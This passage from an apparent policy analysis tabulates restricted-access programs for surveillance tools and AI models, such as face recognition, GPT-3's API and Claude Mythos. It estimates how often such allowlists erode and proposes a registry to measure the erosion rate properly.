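| Swedish preventive surveillance | Early 1970s | Foreigners the state wanted to deport but could not | Statute | Held | Held |
| Danish police DNA database | 2000 | Registering people charged with serious crimes | Statute | In use for burglaries | In use for burglaries |
| GEDmatch | May 2018 | Police searches for violent crimes | Terms of service | Widened | Widened |
| FamilyTreeDNA | 2019 | Police searches in four kinds of case | Company policy | Unknown | Unknown |
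| ICE's use of Clearview AI | June 2019 | Child exploitation cases | Stated purpose | In use for other crimes | Widened |
| Google celebrity recognition | October 2019 | Media companies, professional content, celebrities | Review and fixed gallery | Held | Held |
| OpenAI's GPT-3 API | June 2020 | Approved customers and apps | Review | Held | Waitlist gone, review remained |
| PimEyes | Summer 2020 | Searches for one's own face | Tick box | Breached | Breached |
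| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | A small group of users | Waitlist | Open to all | Open to all |
| Clearview AI settlement | May 2022 | Government users, with exceptions | Court order | Held | Held |
| Microsoft face recognition | June 2022 | Approved customers and uses | Review | Held | Held |
| New Orleans police | July 2022 | Requests in violent crime cases | Ordinance | Probably breached | Probably breached |
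| Voice Engine | March 2024 | Selected partners | Approval | Held | More customers, still by approval |
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | Noncommercial predictions with listed molecules | Website limits | Replaced | Replaced |
| Meta's scam ad checks | October 2024 | Matching public figures in suspect ads | Meta's own system | More countries, stricter consent | No further change known |
| Army command's use of Clearview AI | 2025 | Five users | Licenses | Held | – |
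| CBP's use of Clearview AI | June 2025 | Two Border Patrol sectors | Licenses | Widened | – |
| Sora likenesses | September 2025 | Living people who gave permission | Recorded consent | Unknown | – |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber | February 2026 | Selected partners | Vetting | Widened by month 3 | – |
| Claude Mythos | April 2026 | About 50 organizations | Vetting | Widened by month 6 | – |
| GPT-Rosalind | April 2026 | Approved US enterprises | Vetting | More countries by month 5 | – |
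| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Security partners | Unpublished weights | Planned opening after two weeks | – |
| Anthropic's life sciences program | August 2026 | Vetted biologists | Vetting | – | – |

Fourteen of these lists have a known state after 24 months. Eight had eroded, four had held, and two, Voice Engine and Meta's scam ad checks, had grown while keeping or tightening their main condition. Excluding the last two, two-thirds of the lists had eroded. But if an eroded list is 20 times as likely to attract attention as an intact one, as in the invented example of 1,000 lists, the same count would fit a true erosion rate of about 9%.

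The lists that held may not have been effective, because most restricted capabilities that had at least partial substitutes, such as Amazon's service or PimEyes. Only the Swedish surveillance limit restricted something that nobody else could legally supply.

Legally backed lists held more often than the others, but the difference could easily be luck. Two of the four lists backed by a statute, ordinance or court order held for 24 months, compared with two of the other ten. If someone assigned the four successes to the 14 lists at random, at least two would land on the legally backed lists 31% of the time.

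The lists that relied on a promise or a stated purpose did worst. GEDmatch, PimEyes and ICE had all gone beyond what they promised or stated within about a year. Google and Microsoft checked both the customer and the intended use before switching the feature on. OpenAI did the same with GPT-3 but dismantled its review in 29 months. Face recognition was a sideline for Google and Microsoft, while the API was OpenAI's first commercial product, so the commercial theory of erosion fits all three cases, though three are far too few to test it.

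### A registry that would settle the rate

Measuring how fast allowlists erode would require a registry that records each one at launch, before anyone knows how it will turn out. Each entry would give the launch date, the permitted users, subjects and tasks, the method of enforcement, and any condition for widening the list. It would also name the tests for deciding whether a rival's product is equivalent, so that nobody could choose a convenient test later.

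Every six months, the registry's staff would save a copy of the rules and run the equivalence tests on rival products. They would also need to actively look for breaches, for instance by applying for access as a customer who should be refused. If the New Orleans council had asked officers each quarter where their face matches came from, instead of counting requests to one center, it might have learned about Project NOLA years earlier.

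The staff would have to count each retired service only for the time it ran. Suppose the registry starts with 100 lists. In the first year 10 erode, and at the end of it companies retire 20 services whose lists are intact. Of the remaining 70 lists, 14 erode in the second year. A list has a 90% chance of lasting the first year and, if it does, an 80% chance of lasting the second, so its chance of lasting both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Counting the retired services as failures would lower the figure to 56%, and counting them as successes would raise it to 76%.

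A hundred lists would be enough for a rough answer. If half of all lists last two years, a random sample of 100 would usually give an estimate within about 10 percentage points of the true figure, compared with 26 points for a sample of 14. The sample would have to be random, or at least include every list from some group of companies. If registration were voluntary, a company could register only the lists it expected to keep.
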